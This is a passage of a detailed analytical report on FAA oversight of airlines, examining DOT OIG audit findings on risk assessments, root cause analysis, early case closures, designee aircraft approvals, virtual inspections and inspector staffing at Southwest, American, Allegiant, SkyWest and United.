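The same investigation substantiated a whistleblower's allegation that the FAA had been permissive in overseeing Southwest's weight and balance data. It relied heavily on the OIG's audit for this finding, so it isn't independent confirmation.

New technology for counting bags probably contributed to the improvement. Under the FAA's guidance, if staff don't use a control as intended, the airline should correct that, for instance by retraining them. If the control fails even when staff use it as intended, the airline has to return to risk management and redesign it. Counting by hand had gone wrong thousands of times, which suggests that Southwest needed a new method more than it needed more careful loaders. An inspector who had questioned the low rating in 2018 might have asked for that redesign earlier.

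### Risk assessments that inspectors did not read

The FAA at least knew Southwest's rating in the weight-and-balance case. In two other cases at the airline, inspectors had not looked at the risk assessment.

New rules required airlines to train pilots to recover from unexpected events such as stalls and bounced landings, and Southwest proposed major changes to its training programme. The FAA manager responsible for airline training systems called them the biggest change to pilot training in decades. Southwest had not done the required risk assessment, but inspectors approved the changes without asking whether it had evaluated their effect on safety.

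The rules on risk management apply to any revision of an existing system, including one the FAA requires. The OIG thought Southwest should have considered factors specific to the airline, such as its continuing operational problems and its operating environment. The FAA's SMS programme office was concerned that Southwest might have devised a process that let it bypass required assessments, but the OIG did not establish that the airline had done so.

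The other case was a February 2019 flight to Bradley International Airport in Connecticut. Southwest sent the flight, with 146 passengers, into known turbulence, low-level wind shear and gusts stronger than its pilots are trained for. Both wings hit the runway on the first of three failed landing attempts, and the crew diverted to another airport.

FAA investigators identified the pilots' loss of control, wind shear and gusting crosswinds as factors, and the agency recommended that Southwest consider including gusts in all its wind limits. The FAA did not know that the airline's own risk assessment had concluded that these factors were not hazards. Airlines don't rate factors they have decided are not hazards, so an inspector who reads only the ratings would never see the disagreement. The FAA could have found it by comparing its list of factors with the airline's.

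The FAA also had trouble handling the Southwest pilots' report of the same event, which they filed under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), the employee reporting scheme. A committee of FAA, airline and union representatives decides which reports to accept, and the Department of Transportation found that it accepted this one before the FAA had finished investigating. The OIG calls the event a serious incident, and the department calls it an accident.

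### Training inspectors to question a rating

Senior FAA managers told the OIG that the staff responsible for Southwest were not prepared to oversee its SMS when the FAA accepted it, because the agency had rushed implementation and training to meet regulatory deadlines. The manager of the SMS programme office also said the FAA did not want inspectors to view an SMS as a stand-alone programme. This is reasonable in principle, because risk management should be part of all an airline's work, but it may have meant that no one was specifically responsible for reading risk assessments.

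The OIG asked the FAA to write guidance on how to evaluate an airline's risk assessments. The FAA promised it by 30 September 2021, the latest date it gave for any of the 11 Southwest recommendations. Three weeks after that date, in its report on American, the OIG also asked the FAA to train inspectors to evaluate risk assessments. The FAA agreed and planned to start by the end of 2022, after assessing inspectors' competencies to find out what training they needed. In November 2022, the FAA said it was still "making progress" on the Southwest recommendations.

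The SkyWest and United audits suggest that the training had not solved the problem. In its 2025 SkyWest audit, DOT OIG recommended teaching managers and inspectors how to identify and resolve systemic hazards, and its website lists all seven of the audit's recommendations as open. The United audit also recommended training in using airlines' SMS data. These skills are broader than reading a risk matrix, but an inspector who lacks them is unlikely to challenge an airline's rating.

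The FAA now relies more on inspectors' judgment of these systems. Under its 2026 guidance, inspectors assign a maturity level to an airline's SMS, which indicates how well the airline can manage known risks. The FAA can direct more of its attention elsewhere as inspectors gain confidence in an airline. If an airline underrates its hazards, its records will show few serious risks and few decisions that need a vice president. An inspector who takes those ratings at face value could give the airline a high maturity level, and the FAA would then inspect it less.

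## Root causes and the closing of violations

An airline can rate a hazard correctly and still fix the wrong thing if it misidentifies the cause of the violation. Under the Compliance Program, the FAA gives up a penalty in return for a lasting correction, so its inspectors have to judge whether the airline has found and dealt with the real cause. The Inspector General's auditors examined this most closely at American Airlines, where they read the files of 60 closed cases.

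### The steps of a compliance action

The FAA introduced compliance actions in its *Flight Standards Service Compliance Policy* (2015), a notice to inspectors, and has changed the record-keeping rules several times since. The table applies the steps to the invented airline whose manual did not assign anyone to compare engine oil readings. The checks in the second column combine the FAA's instructions with questions that follow from them.

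| Step | What the inspector should verify | At the invented airline |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the violation | The airline has ended it everywhere, not only where the inspector found it | An engineer compares recent readings for every engine this week |
| Choose the response | Whether the violation was intentional or reckless, whether the airline cooperates, and whether an earlier fix failed | A first finding, no sign of intent, a willing airline |
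| Find the root cause | The explanation gives a reason, has evidence behind it and does more than repeat the finding | A manual revision dropped the task when the airline merged two departments |
| Agree on a correction | Every cause has a remedy, a person in charge and a date | The engineer gets the task, and staff who revise manuals must check that every task still has an owner |
| Validate the correction | The airline has made the change, and the change works | Six months later, the inspector samples the comparisons and counts the shutdowns |
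| Close the case | The record connects the finding, the cause, the correction and the follow-up | The inspector closes the item and writes to the airline |

The value of the later steps depends on the third. "Nobody compared the readings" is true but only repeats the inspector's finding. Assigning an engineer would fix the problem with the oil readings, but the next manual revision could drop another task in the same way.

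Sources differ on who does the root cause analysis. According to Aviation Week's *Checklist*, the inspector does it after establishing the facts. DOT OIG describes it as the airline's job, with the inspector collaborating. If the airline and the inspector work out the cause together, the inspector later has to judge an explanation he or she helped develop.

The FAA also gave inspectors worked examples. In one, an inspector finds incomplete pilot records at a small airline and has the airline correct them on the spot. The inspector finds more gaps on the next visit, so the airline changes its office procedures. When the records are still incomplete a few months later, the inspector opens an enforcement investigation. The FAA's revised notice, *Flight Standards Service Compliance Policy* (2016), added that the airline must still fix the problem permanently, whatever the result of the enforcement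 case. The inspector still has to find out whether the staff had training, whether managers supervised the new procedure and whether the airline checks its own work.

### Why "the mechanic erred" is not enough

The auditors objected to replies like American's about a cabin door. In September 2019 the FAA found that mechanics had overlooked a step on a task card for passenger doors. American wrote back that "the Root Cause was complacency of the Supervisor", and the FAA accepted this. In a January 2018 case, a mechanic had signed every step on a card for fuselage repairs, including steps that did not apply. The airline reported that he was unable to explain why, and the FAA accepted that too.

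If one supervisor's complacency is the cause, the remedy is to speak to that supervisor. But the next supervisor gets the same card, and as many cards to check in the same time. An analysis has to look for what made the mistake likely, because the airline can change that for everyone. Health care uses the same standard. Under New Jersey's *Root Cause Analysis Grid*, a form for analysing incidents, a human error "must have a preceding cause".

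American properly identified the root cause when the FAA found mechanics recording excessive pressure in hot tyres. The airline investigated and concluded that the maintenance manual did not clearly say that a hot tyre may exceed the maximum operating pressure. Coaching those mechanics would have left the manual unclear for everyone else who uses it.

The auditors' example of a failed analysis dates from 2016. The FAA told American that unidentified aircraft parts had been found in an administrative building, on a paper recycling bin and on top of lockers. The parts lacked proper tags showing whether they were usable, so a mechanic could have fitted a faulty one. American replied that the parts had been on the recycling bin and that it could not determine why. The FAA accepted this response as well.

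An airline that tries and fails to find out who left a part on a bin can still ask how parts leave a workshop or storeroom without a tag, and whether anyone would notice one missing.

The standard has limits, because an investigator can always ask "why" once more, and sometimes a well-trained mechanic with a clear manual and enough time forgets. An investigator can sensibly stop at a cause that the airline controls and that would affect the next person doing the job. The auditors' wording is also loose. They asked the FAA to stop accepting "human factors issues" as root causes, although they define human factors as the study of how people interact with the rest of a system. Fatigue and badly designed task cards are human factors in that sense, and both can be good root causes. The auditors meant that an airline should not stop at the individual's mistake.

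### The sample at American

DOT OIG obtained a list of all 516 maintenance compliance actions at American from fiscal years 2016 to 2020 and randomly selected 60 closed ones. These contained 185 violations, dating from March 2016 to March 2020. (For their analysis of risk ratings, the auditors counted 193 findings in the same 60 cases, and they do not explain the difference.)

| What American gave as the cause | Violations | Share of 185 |
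|---|---|---|
| No cause, or the finding repeated as the cause | 50 | 27% |
| Human error | 121 | 65% |
| A thorough investigation, without an explicit statement of the cause | 14 | 8% |

The auditors classed the first two groups, 171 violations or 92 percent, as failures. They gave the airline credit for the last group even though its replies did not state the underlying cause. If American wrote that its managers had "coached and counseled" an employee and gave no other reason for the mistake, the auditors counted the violation as human error.

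The 92 percent therefore depends heavily on the rule that human error is not a root cause. The FAA added that rule to its inspector guidance only in October 2020, seven months after the last violation in the sample. Earlier guidance was mixed. The 2015 notice told airlines and inspectors to expect mistakes and build protections against them, and it warned against blame. But it also listed "simple mistakes" among the sources of violations, and it named complacency, alongside shortcomings in the larger system, as a reason professionals drift from procedures. An inspector who had read it could reasonably have accepted a supervisor's complacency as a root cause.

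By the standard of the time, the fairest figure is probably the 27 percent for which American gave no cause at all. That is still a poor result, because the FAA told inspectors in a 2016 notice to record why each violation happened, "including each root cause". The 92 percent remains relevant to whether the airline's corrections were likely to last, since an analysis that looks no further than the mechanic's error is equally weak whether or not the FAA has banned it.

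The figure is also likely to be less precise than one from 185 independent violations, because the auditors randomly drew cases that contained about three violations each on average. Violations in one case usually share an inspector and a reply from the airline, so they are likely to have similar results. The OIG published no margin of error, but a rough calculation gives a 95 percent margin of about 4 percentage points if all 185 violations were independent. If the violations in each case were always alike, the sample would behave more like 60 observations, and the margin would be about 7 points or somewhat more. Even then, the share would be well above 80 percent, so the definition of a root cause affects the result far more than the sampling does.

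The audit was also limited to closed cases, so the sample excluded any in which an inspector had rejected American's explanation and was still waiting for a better one. Inspectors and the airline said they had worked out causes together in discussions, but neither could produce records of them when the auditors asked. Some of those discussions may have gone deeper than the letters, but without records nobody can check, including an inspector who takes over a case.

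The auditors thought weak analysis had probably led to repeated violations. Record-keeping errors, such as failing to document a required step, appeared in 29 of the 60 cases. This is suggestive at best, because American employs thousands of mechanics who sign task cards every day, missing signatures are among the easiest faults for an inspector to spot, and the audit does not compare American with an airline that analyses causes well. In its 2015 notice, the FAA had also cautioned that repeated violations of one regulation may have unrelated causes, since many regulations are broadly worded. But the FAA office did not know the causes of most of these violations, so it could not tell whether they were related.

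### Training in root cause analysis

The auditors attributed the problem partly to inadequate training. Of 18 maintenance inspectors they asked, five had received no training in root cause analysis. The other 13 had received some, such as a two-hour computer course, but six of them, including managers, said the courses lacked the detail needed to judge whether a correction would address the cause.

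The OIG recommended training closer to what the aviation industry uses. The FAA agreed and set the same timetable as for its training in risk assessments. If the training started at the end of 2022, that would be three years after the Allegiant audit, in which the OIG had already asked the FAA to review the quality of its training on this subject.

Training would help an inspector with a difficult case, such as a plausible but incomplete account of why an engine part failed. A lack of training seems a less likely explanation for the recycling bin case, because an inspector doesn't need a course to see that "we could not determine why" does not identify a cause. But asking again takes time and keeps the case open. The auditors did not examine whether workload or pressure to close cases made inspectors less inclined to ask.

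### Closing cases before the work was done

American proposed 394 corrective actions for the 185 violations, and FAA inspectors accepted every one. The 100 percent acceptance rate follows largely from the choice of sample, because inspectors close a case when they accept the airline's proposals. It does not show how often an inspector had first sent a proposal back.

The dates are better evidence, because they show that inspectors closed 20 of the 394 actions (5 percent) before American could have carried them out. In one 2018 case about maintenance procedures and tool calibration, an inspector approved the airline's plan and recorded that the FAA had validated it, although according to American's own letter, 8 of the 19 actions would not be complete for up to five and a half months. If those eight are among the 20, as they presumably are, this case accounts for 40 percent of the early closures.

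Another case concerned incorrectly signed work cards. One day after American replied, the FAA closed the case and told the airline that it had verified the fixes, although one was not due for another month. The auditors pointed out that an airline that receives such a letter may believe it has nothing left to do.

Inspectors told the auditors that FAA guidance at the time let them close a compliance action before the airline had finished its corrections, provided they kept a separate follow-up inspection open in the database. The agency's 2016 notice is consistent with that account. It said that changes to an airline's manuals or procedures normally needed a follow-up, and it let inspectors schedule a long one separately if they noted it in the original record. It normally required no follow-up for a simple mistake that an inspector had dealt with by counselling.

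Closing a case before the follow-up inspection made some sense, since a correction can take months and an office may not want hundreds of nearly finished cases on its list. But it worked only if someone could trace the closed case to its follow-up. When the auditors asked, inspectors could not find the follow-up inspections because they had not clearly linked them to the compliance actions. This finding is more serious than the 5 percent of actions, 20 in all, whose dates prove that inspectors closed them too early. For the other 374, American may well have done the work, but the FAA could not show that anyone had checked whether it solved the problem. The FAA's rules for voluntary disclosures were stricter because inspectors had to validate the airline's fixes before closing a case.

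The FAA had begun to tighten the rules before the audit came out. In March 2021, FAA's *How to Document Regulatory Compliance Actions and Enforcement Actions in SAS* (2021) instructed principal inspectors to keep an action item open until they had validated that the correction was effective. The OIG's two recommendations on closure were to link each case to its validation inspection and to send no closing letter before validation. The FAA agreed to both and promised to carry them out by 30 September 2022. In June 2022 it reissued its instructions as FAA's *How to Document Regulatory Compliance Actions and Enforcement Actions in SAS* (2022), which required inspectors to link all related records, from the discovery of the violation to the check on the correction, so that they "tell the whole story".

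Rules like these help only if offices open compliance actions. In its SkyWest audit, DOT OIG found that leaders of the FAA office overseeing the airline were directing inspectors to use a method that is not in the guidance. It recommended that the FAA make sure inspectors do not send general correspondence letters in place of compliance action letters. An inspector who handles a violation with a general correspondence letter presumably does not have to keep the item open until the fix works.

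SkyWest also shows how closed cases can give a false impression of progress. The office had spent more than four years on the airline's remote return to service, in which staff approve an aircraft for flight after maintenance without being there in person. It had resolved 26 of 32 issues with compliance actions and other tools, but the violations continued, according to passages of the audit quoted in Aviation News. The auditors also found that inspectors did not always recognise a repeated violation. When they do not, each case can look like a first offence that deserves a cooperative response.

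### What the Allegiant audit found

The auditors had found the same weakness at Allegiant two years before the American report. Inspectors had not documented the risks of the airline's engine shutdowns or correctly assessed the root causes of its maintenance problems. Aviation Maintenance Magazine quoted the auditors' criticism that the FAA had not given inspectors the guidance and comprehensive training they needed to judge whether Allegiant's corrections were satisfactory. The OIG recommended that the FAA revise its guidance so that inspectors would confirm an airline's corrections before closing a case.

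Fortune (2016), summarising a newspaper investigation, reported that after two near-accidents involving faulty maintenance, in 2013 and 2015, Allegiant told the FAA that it would change its procedures and paid no fine. The first came two years before the Compliance Program, so the new policy cannot fully explain the FAA's apparent leniency towards the airline.

In response to the audit, the FAA said its compliance actions at Allegiant had improved safety but gave no figures, as Jackson and Lowenstein reported in *Inspector general report says FAA missed safety risks with Allegiant Air*. Allegiant objected that the report mainly concerned events from years earlier and an aircraft type, the MD-80, that it had since retired. Retiring the MD-80s would have removed any cause specific to those aircraft, but a cause in how the airline trained mechanics or planned repairs could have carried over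 to the new fleet. The cause is therefore worth establishing even after the aircraft have been retired.

The audit also criticised the program's guidance for leaving out the severity of a violation's outcome. The FAA had done this deliberately, and wrote in its 2015 notice that the outcome of an event does not determine whether the behaviour behind it was acceptable. This is defensible, because luck often decides whether a loose bolt lands in a field or an engine, and two mechanics who make the same mistake should get similar treatment.

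But the auditors were also concerned about violations that "could result in catastrophic outcomes", and an inspector can estimate how bad a violation could have been without knowing how the flight ended. The FAA's own policy statement, which the 2015 notice reproduces, calls for strong enforcement against violations that "otherwise present an unacceptable risk to safety". The agency left that criterion out of the steps it gave inspectors, which dealt with intent, cooperation and repetition. It could have met much of the auditors' objection by adding a question about risk to those steps.

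### Whether the FAA can require a written analysis

When the Compliance Program began, the FAA did not require airlines to put their root cause analyses in writing. American Airlines said it discussed its conclusions with inspectors in person. The local FAA office began requiring written determinations in mid-2018, but many of these still did not meet the auditors' criteria. The OIG recommended a control to ensure that inspectors always obtain a written analysis that looks beyond human error.

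The FAA agreed only in part. It said it could ask for a root cause determination during an investigation, but no statute or regulation specifically required an airline to provide one. The OIG replied that the FAA had long taken a broader view of its power to obtain airlines' records under 14 CFR 119.59, the regulation on tests and inspections of airlines.

The two sides seem to have been arguing about slightly different things. The power to obtain records lets an inspector see an analysis that an airline has written, but it is less clear that it obliges the airline to write one, so the FAA's caution on that point is understandable. The question may matter little in practice, since American supplied written determinations once its local office began to require them. The FAA also acknowledged that it could turn to enforcement if an airline was not effectively identifying and addressing root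 causes. An inspector can therefore tell an airline that the FAA has no basis for closing the case cooperatively without a written analysis.

The FAA offered instead to publish a policy by the end of 2022 on how its staff should request and analyse the output of an airline's safety management system. The OIG was willing to accept this if the new guidance made clear that human error is not a root cause. The FAA did not explain in its reply how it would keep inspectors from accepting human error as one, so the recommendation was still unresolved when the report came out. The October 2020 guidance already contained the rule, so the remaining dispute was largely about how the agency would make sure that inspectors followed it.

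The agency took a similar position in response to the SkyWest audit. It declined to adopt uniform procedures for obtaining airlines' data, saying that its offices and airlines deal with each other in different ways, according to AirlineGeeks' *Report Criticizes FAA Oversight of SkyWest*. Local flexibility can be useful, but it also means that the data an airline must provide depends on which office requests it.

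### Cooperation and penalties

Encouraging people to report mistakes is only part of the FAA's argument for cooperation. In the 2015 notice, the agency also reasoned that even dedicated professionals make errors and that inspectors should save enforcement for reckless or uncooperative operators. It distinguished accountability, which concerns what a person will do differently, from blame, which concerns punishment for what has already happened. For example, a fine for the untagged parts would not have shown how they ended up in the recycling bin.

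The benefit of a cooperative policy depends on the airline analysing why a violation happened. A penalty gives an airline some reason to avoid a repeat even if nobody understands the cause. A compliance action that ends with a coached mechanic costs the airline little and leaves the cause in place. The findings at American Airlines are therefore more damaging to a cooperative policy than they would have been to the old one. They do not show that penalties would work better, because the auditors did not examine whether American analysed its violations more carefully when the FAA was sending it letters of correction.

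The FAA itself was not measuring the program's results and had little evidence of whether it worked. In 2018, Congress asked GAO to review the program. GAO recommended, among other things, that the agency give someone authority to oversee it and evaluate whether it was effective. By then, the program had replaced a large part of the FAA's enforcement work.

The agency has at least made its policy firmer. In the April 2021 version of its compliance order, FAA (2021) warned that an airline's reluctance or failure to adopt fixes "might result in enforcement". FAA's *Order 8000.373C* (2022), issued fourteen months later, states that legal enforcement "is appropriate" when an airline refuses or fails to adopt them. An inspector could cite the newer order to an airline that keeps blaming its mechanics. It would have been hard to use against American in the sampled cases, because the FAA had accepted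 the airline's explanations and told it the cases were closed.

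## Reviewing documents instead of aircraft, and the shortage of inspectors

FAA inspectors closed cases at American based on the airline's written accounts of its own corrections. Designees, private individuals who inspect on the FAA's behalf, relied on documents in much the same way when they approved 88 used aircraft for Southwest between 2014 and 2018. Southwest had bought the planes mostly from foreign airlines, and DOT OIG later concluded that it had been flying the 88 aircraft in an unknown state of airworthiness.

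### What a conformity check has to establish

A used aircraft may have earlier repairs that need their own regular inspections, such as a patch that mechanics in another country put on its skin after a ground vehicle hit it. The conformity check establishes whether the aircraft, with all its repairs, still matches the design the FAA approved. It also covers airworthiness directives, which are FAA orders to inspect or modify a particular type of aircraft.

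Reviewing records and inspecting aircraft can each reveal things that the other misses. A repair hidden behind a cabin panel may still appear in the maintenance records. An inspector may find that a mechanic used the wrong material in a repair that looks complete in the records.

Although the process normally takes three to four weeks, the designees approved 71 of Southwest's 88 aircraft (81 percent) on the same day the repair station inspected them.

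Designees told the auditors that they had used the airline's summaries instead of doing an independent analysis, in order to meet the airline's timelines. A same-day approval doesn't by itself prove that a designee skipped the work, since he could have spent the previous weeks reading the records. The designees also had an incentive to work quickly, because Southwest had hired them and an aircraft earns no revenue until it is approved.

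A summary contains only what the person who compiled it knew or chose to include. If Southwest's staff had missed a repair in the previous owner's files, a designee who checked only the summary would miss it too.

### What the later checks found

About three years after the first approvals, inspectors from the FAA office that oversees Southwest began to find improper repairs on these aircraft during routine surveillance, as well as supporting documents that had not been translated into English. The FAA and Southwest then agreed on a two-year plan to verify all 88 aircraft.

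| Date | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the plan | Southwest's initial actions | No discrepancies |
| November 2018 | Limited visual inspections of 32 aircraft, done overnight | No discrepancies |
| December 2018 | End of the full review of records | 360 major repairs that Southwest had not known about, and 44 alternative methods of complying with airworthiness directives |
| February 2019 | In-depth physical inspections, first 10 aircraft | 5 with undocumented or nonconforming repairs |
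| 4 October 2019 | In-depth inspections, 39 aircraft so far | 24 with undocumented, nonconforming or unverifiable repairs |
| 8 January 2020 | In-depth inspections, 67 aircraft so far | 38 with findings in the primary structure |

The overnight inspections in November covered aircraft whose records Southwest was still reviewing. They found nothing, but within weeks the airline had listed 360 previously unknown major repairs across the group. A visual check lasting a few hours could hardly have found most of them, so the inspections were weak evidence that the aircraft were sound.

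In this case, a thorough review of the records found far more than a brief inspection of the aircraft did. The designees erred by reading the airline's summary of the files instead of the files themselves.

Even complete records would not have been enough, though. According to the FAA's reply to the audit, Southwest had reported 125 findings in the primary structure by January 2020, and 88 of them (70 percent) were documented repairs that did not conform to the standard. Another 18 were undocumented and not equivalent to an approved repair, and the remaining 19 were undocumented but equivalent. A careful reader might have spotted some of the nonconforming repairs from the paperwork, but mechanics probably found many of them only by comparing the repair with its description.

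The auditors' examples included improper repairs to fuselage skin and to vapour barriers, which keep fuel and fuel vapour out of the cabin and cargo hold. According to the FAA, a badly installed major repair, or a failure to do the related inspections, could cause a catastrophic event. Southwest also reported 69 less serious findings in composite structures, which the FAA does not consider fatigue-critical on these aircraft.

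The first 39 aircraft were not a random sample, because Southwest did the in-depth inspections during scheduled maintenance, so the faults might have been concentrated in the aircraft that came in first. The January figures provide little evidence of this, since 57 percent of the 67 aircraft had findings, compared with 62 percent of the first 39. However, the two counts may use slightly different definitions of a finding.

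### Which aircraft the 150,000 flights count

The best-known figures in the audit are more than 150,000 flights and as many as 17.2 million passengers put at risk. DOT OIG attributes them in the body of the report to the 24 aircraft with confirmed deficiencies. The auditors write in the note on methods that they extracted the records of all flights on the 88 aircraft before Southwest had completed its comprehensive inspections, up to 30 April 2019. A reader of the note alone would think the figures covered all 88.

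Rough arithmetic suggests that 24 aircraft made the 150,000 flights, as stated in the body of the report, rather than all 88. Divided among 24 aircraft, the flights come to 6,250 each, or about three and a half years of flying at five flights a day, a plausible rate for a short-haul airline. Divided among 88, they come to about 1,700 each, or less than a year of flying by April 2019. That seems far too low, because the designees had been approving these aircraft since 2014. The auditors probably extracted the records for all 88 but counted only the flights of the 24, though they do not explain this step.

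If so, the figures leave out every flight by the 49 aircraft that Southwest had not yet inspected, and every flight after April 2019. The number of flights on aircraft whose condition nobody had verified must have been considerably higher. The passenger figure counts journeys, so someone who flew ten times on these aircraft is counted ten times. Neither figure measures how likely an accident was.

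### Why the aircraft kept flying

The FAA agreed that Southwest could keep operating the aircraft until July 2020 while it finished the inspections and repairs. The principal maintenance inspector explained that the airline had reviewed the issues it felt posed the highest risk and had found no further discrepancies. As with the baggage weights, the FAA had accepted the airline's own assessment of the risk in place of compliance.

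Inspecting the aircraft during scheduled maintenance, when mechanics already have them partly open, costs much less than taking them out of service just for an inspection, and grounding all 88 at once would have cancelled many flights. These reasons for the plan became weaker once the records review revealed 360 previously unknown major repairs. The FAA could then have grounded the aircraft with the most worrying repairs or asked for a faster schedule.

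Southwest could have inspected the aircraft faster. It inspected 29 between its February 2019 summary and 4 October, then another 28 in the next three months. During those three months, after the auditors' briefing on 24 October, the FAA's Director of Audit and Evaluation wrote to the Administrator requesting immediate action on the remaining aircraft and raising the possibility of suspending or revoking their airworthiness certificates.

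The FAA instead asked Southwest for more risk assessments. The airline had to search each remaining aircraft's service history for accidents, tail strikes, hard landings and repairs to structure prone to fatigue. It also had to check flight recorder data for signs of fatigue and look at trends in other aircraft from the same country or region. The assessments were a reasonable way to decide which aircraft to inspect first, but a less convincing reason to keep flying them, because they drew partly on the same maintenance histories that had proved unreliable. DOT OIG questioned how the assessments resolved the concern about the 49 aircraft.

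In its reply of 30 January 2020, the FAA agreed that its Southwest office had not followed guidance when it let the aircraft into service. Citing Southwest's own figures, it said the airline had completed the full review on 67 aircraft (76 percent), evaluated 752 repairs, and replaced all the undocumented repairs that were not equivalent and all those that did not conform. Southwest also reported that it had not missed any follow-up inspections required by earlier airworthiness directives.

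The last aircraft was due to go in for inspection on the evening of 31 January. The FAA said it would ground any aircraft not inspected and repaired by that date until the work was complete. The deadline was about five months earlier than originally planned. The agency promised to carry out the OIG's recommendation on the 88 aircraft by 31 March 2020.

### What happened to the designees

The designees' supervisors did not know about the faults. The inspectors who found them did not know how to report a designee's poor work to the office responsible and had no access to the reporting system. Officials in that office still regarded the designees involved as "the best we have".

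The problem might not be limited to Southwest's 88 aircraft, since the designees who approved them could have approved others. DOT OIG recommended reviewing the other certificates those designees had issued, adding a control to ensure that designees verify records themselves, and training inspectors in how to report a designee. The FAA accepted all three recommendations, set a target date of 30 September 2020 and opened an investigation into the designees' performance.

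The FAA's Southwest Airlines office had already withdrawn the airline's ability to do conformity inspections itself in April 2018, and FAA staff now take part in the process for every aircraft Southwest adds. This puts a government inspector closer to the aircraft but gives more work to an office with a limited number of inspectors.

### Virtual inspections at United

In its report on United, dated 18 February 2026, DOT OIG criticised FAA inspectors for inspecting remotely when they should have postponed. AltexSoft's *Federal Audit Says FAA Short on Inspectors for United Maintenance Checks* reported that inspectors did 109 of 273 inspections (40 percent) virtually in 2024. Paddle Your Own Kanoo's *FAA Slammed in New Report That Found it Relied Upon ‘Virtual’ Inspections* (2026) reported that inspectors told the auditors their managers had instructed them to inspect virtually when they lacked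 the resources for a visit.

When the FAA lacks the resources for an on-site inspection, its policy is to postpone the inspection and record the reason as "resources not available". Inspectors who do the inspection virtually have to answer questions about things they cannot see, and at United many answered "not observable". The FAA meant that answer for operational obstacles, such as having to evaluate a de-icing process in summer, according to an Aviation Week article reproduced by JDA Aviation Technology Solutions. In nearly half of the 33 virtual inspection reports the auditors reviewed, inspectors had marked at least 50 percent of the questions "not observable".

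Some inspections work almost as well remotely. At the hypothetical airline with the engine trouble, an inspector on a video call could read the oil records and ask who compares them. But the inspector could not see whether the mechanic who records a reading has looked at the gauge, or whether worn parts are lying unlabelled on the next bench. Airline staff also choose where to point the camera.

A second problem is that the FAA can record a virtual inspection as complete even if the inspector saw only half of what he was supposed to see, whereas a postponed inspection stays in the plan as work still to be done. An airline could therefore look well inspected even though its FAA office lacked the staff to visit it. Behm told Congress that recording virtual inspections this way could distort the FAA's Risk Quantification Models, which help the agency decide which areas to inspect first, because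 the models do not account for the added uncertainty of a virtual inspection.

The FAA said it had gone ahead virtually to put "surveillance continuity and risk-based oversight" first despite limited resources. An inspector does learn more from a video call than from a cancelled visit, but the office could have held the call, recorded what the inspector saw, and still kept the on-site part in the plan as overdue.

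2024 was also the year the FAA gave United the most attention. In April it barred the airline from starting routes to new cities, according to Paddle Your Own Kanoo, and its special evaluation of the airline ran until October. The 40 percent figure covers the local office's work, so it does not discredit that evaluation, but it does suggest that extra scrutiny from headquarters did not give the local office enough people or money for its ordinary inspections.

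### Vacancies and lost knowledge

Behm put the vacancy rate at the FAA's United office at 33 percent, and the auditors' figure dates from July 2025. The auditors also called the office's travel budget insufficient, Bloomberg Government reported. Even with every vacancy filled, the office could not send inspectors to distant hangars if it could not pay for their flights.

Two inspectors oversaw United's engine operation, which handles more than 2,000 engines, and one of them was due to retire in 2026. (The headline of JDA's post gives the figure as 2,000 engines a year, but the article gives no period.) FAA inspectors do not examine every engine, so the ratio alone does not show that two inspectors were too few. They did have to sample enough of the work, follow up what they found and notice trends. After the retirement, the remaining inspector would have to do all of this alone until a successor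 had learned the job.

The 737 fleet was in a similar position. Gizmodo's *Watchdog Says FAA Lacks Resources to Properly Oversee United Airlines* reports that four inspectors covered more than 520 aircraft, and that this staffing technically met the FAA's rules. An office can therefore comply fully and still have very little time for each aircraft.

The shortage also changed how the office used its time. The auditors found that inspectors handled investigations, accidents and incidents first, then surveillance, and then certification if time permitted. That order is reasonable on any given day, because an incident such as a wheel falling off an aircraft needs immediate attention. Over a year, however, the office spends its time on failures that have already happened, and surveillance, which is supposed to catch problems earlier, gets whatever time remains.

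Vacancies seem to cause further vacancies. The OIG found that the heavier workload on the remaining inspectors was contributing to high turnover, according to AirlineGeeks. Inspectors who leave also take knowledge that is seldom in a database, such as which of the airline's workshops tends to be late with its paperwork. In the FAA office overseeing SkyWest, the losses were among managers. Behm said that the FAA had no formal process for handling communication and compliance actions while the office's management changed, and that this delayed the resolution of violations.

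Three of the OIG's six recommendations on United concerned staffing, including one to match the number and expertise of inspectors to the airline's fleet. Two concerned the "not observable" answers. The FAA agreed fully with five of the six. It said it already had a policy on using "not observable", but accepted that managers needed to make clearer when a lack of resources should lead to a postponement. It promised to review its guidance and software. United said little beyond its statement about working closely with the FAA, and Shepardson reported that it declined to comment.

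### How the FAA calculates the number of inspectors

The 33 percent vacancy rate counts only unfilled authorised positions, so it understates the shortage if the FAA authorised too few. The agency has tried to work out how many positions it needs using a staffing model.

A model of this kind estimates an office's workload and converts it into inspector positions. Suppose, with made-up figures, that each of the invented airline's 60 aircraft needs 40 hours of maintenance inspection a year, or 2,400 hours in total. If an inspector has 1,200 hours a year left after investigations, training and leave, the office needs two inspectors. If the database still lists the 45 aircraft the airline had a few years ago, the estimate falls to 1.5, and a manager has to decide whether to fill one position or two.

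The main weakness the auditors found in the FAA's model for staffing inspectors was errors in its data. After the Colgan Air accident in 2009, Congress told the OIG to examine how the FAA assigns inspectors to Part 121 airlines. The FAA introduced a new model in October 2009. By 2013 it was still not fully relying on the results, partly because of concerns that the data were incomplete, inaccurate and out of date, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Lacks a Reliable Model for Determining the Number of Flight Standards*. The auditors judged that the new process did not differ significantly from the ineffective methods it was meant to replace. Regions followed different procedures, which could make staffing decisions subjective and inconsistent across a workforce of about 4,000 inspectors.

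Even with better data entry, a staffing model based on hours from past inspections would understate how many people an office needs if that office had rushed its work for lack of staff. Virtual inspections would lower the estimate further because they involve no travel.

The 2013 auditors also looked at the geographic surveillance program, which supplements the regular inspections. They called it helpful but had concerns about its inspectors' training and workload. Judging by its name, the program probably uses inspectors who work near the places an airline flies to or repairs its aircraft. An office without a travel budget could ask one of them to visit a hangar, if that inspector knows the airline and the aircraft type. The FAA agreed with six of the seven recommendations and partly with the other, and the OIG asked for more information on two of the seven.

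JDA's post lists an August 2021 report on the inspector staffing model among the OIG's criticisms of FAA workforce planning. According to AVweb, the OIG again recommended in its United audit that the FAA re-evaluate its staffing models.

The FAA still uses models to plan its staffing. FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan* (2026) forecasts the need for inspectors and engineers up to fiscal year 2035, accounting for changes in aircraft fleets, expected traffic and staff attrition. In January 2026, the agency's aviation safety organisation had 7,477 employees, including roughly 4,700 inspectors and engineers.

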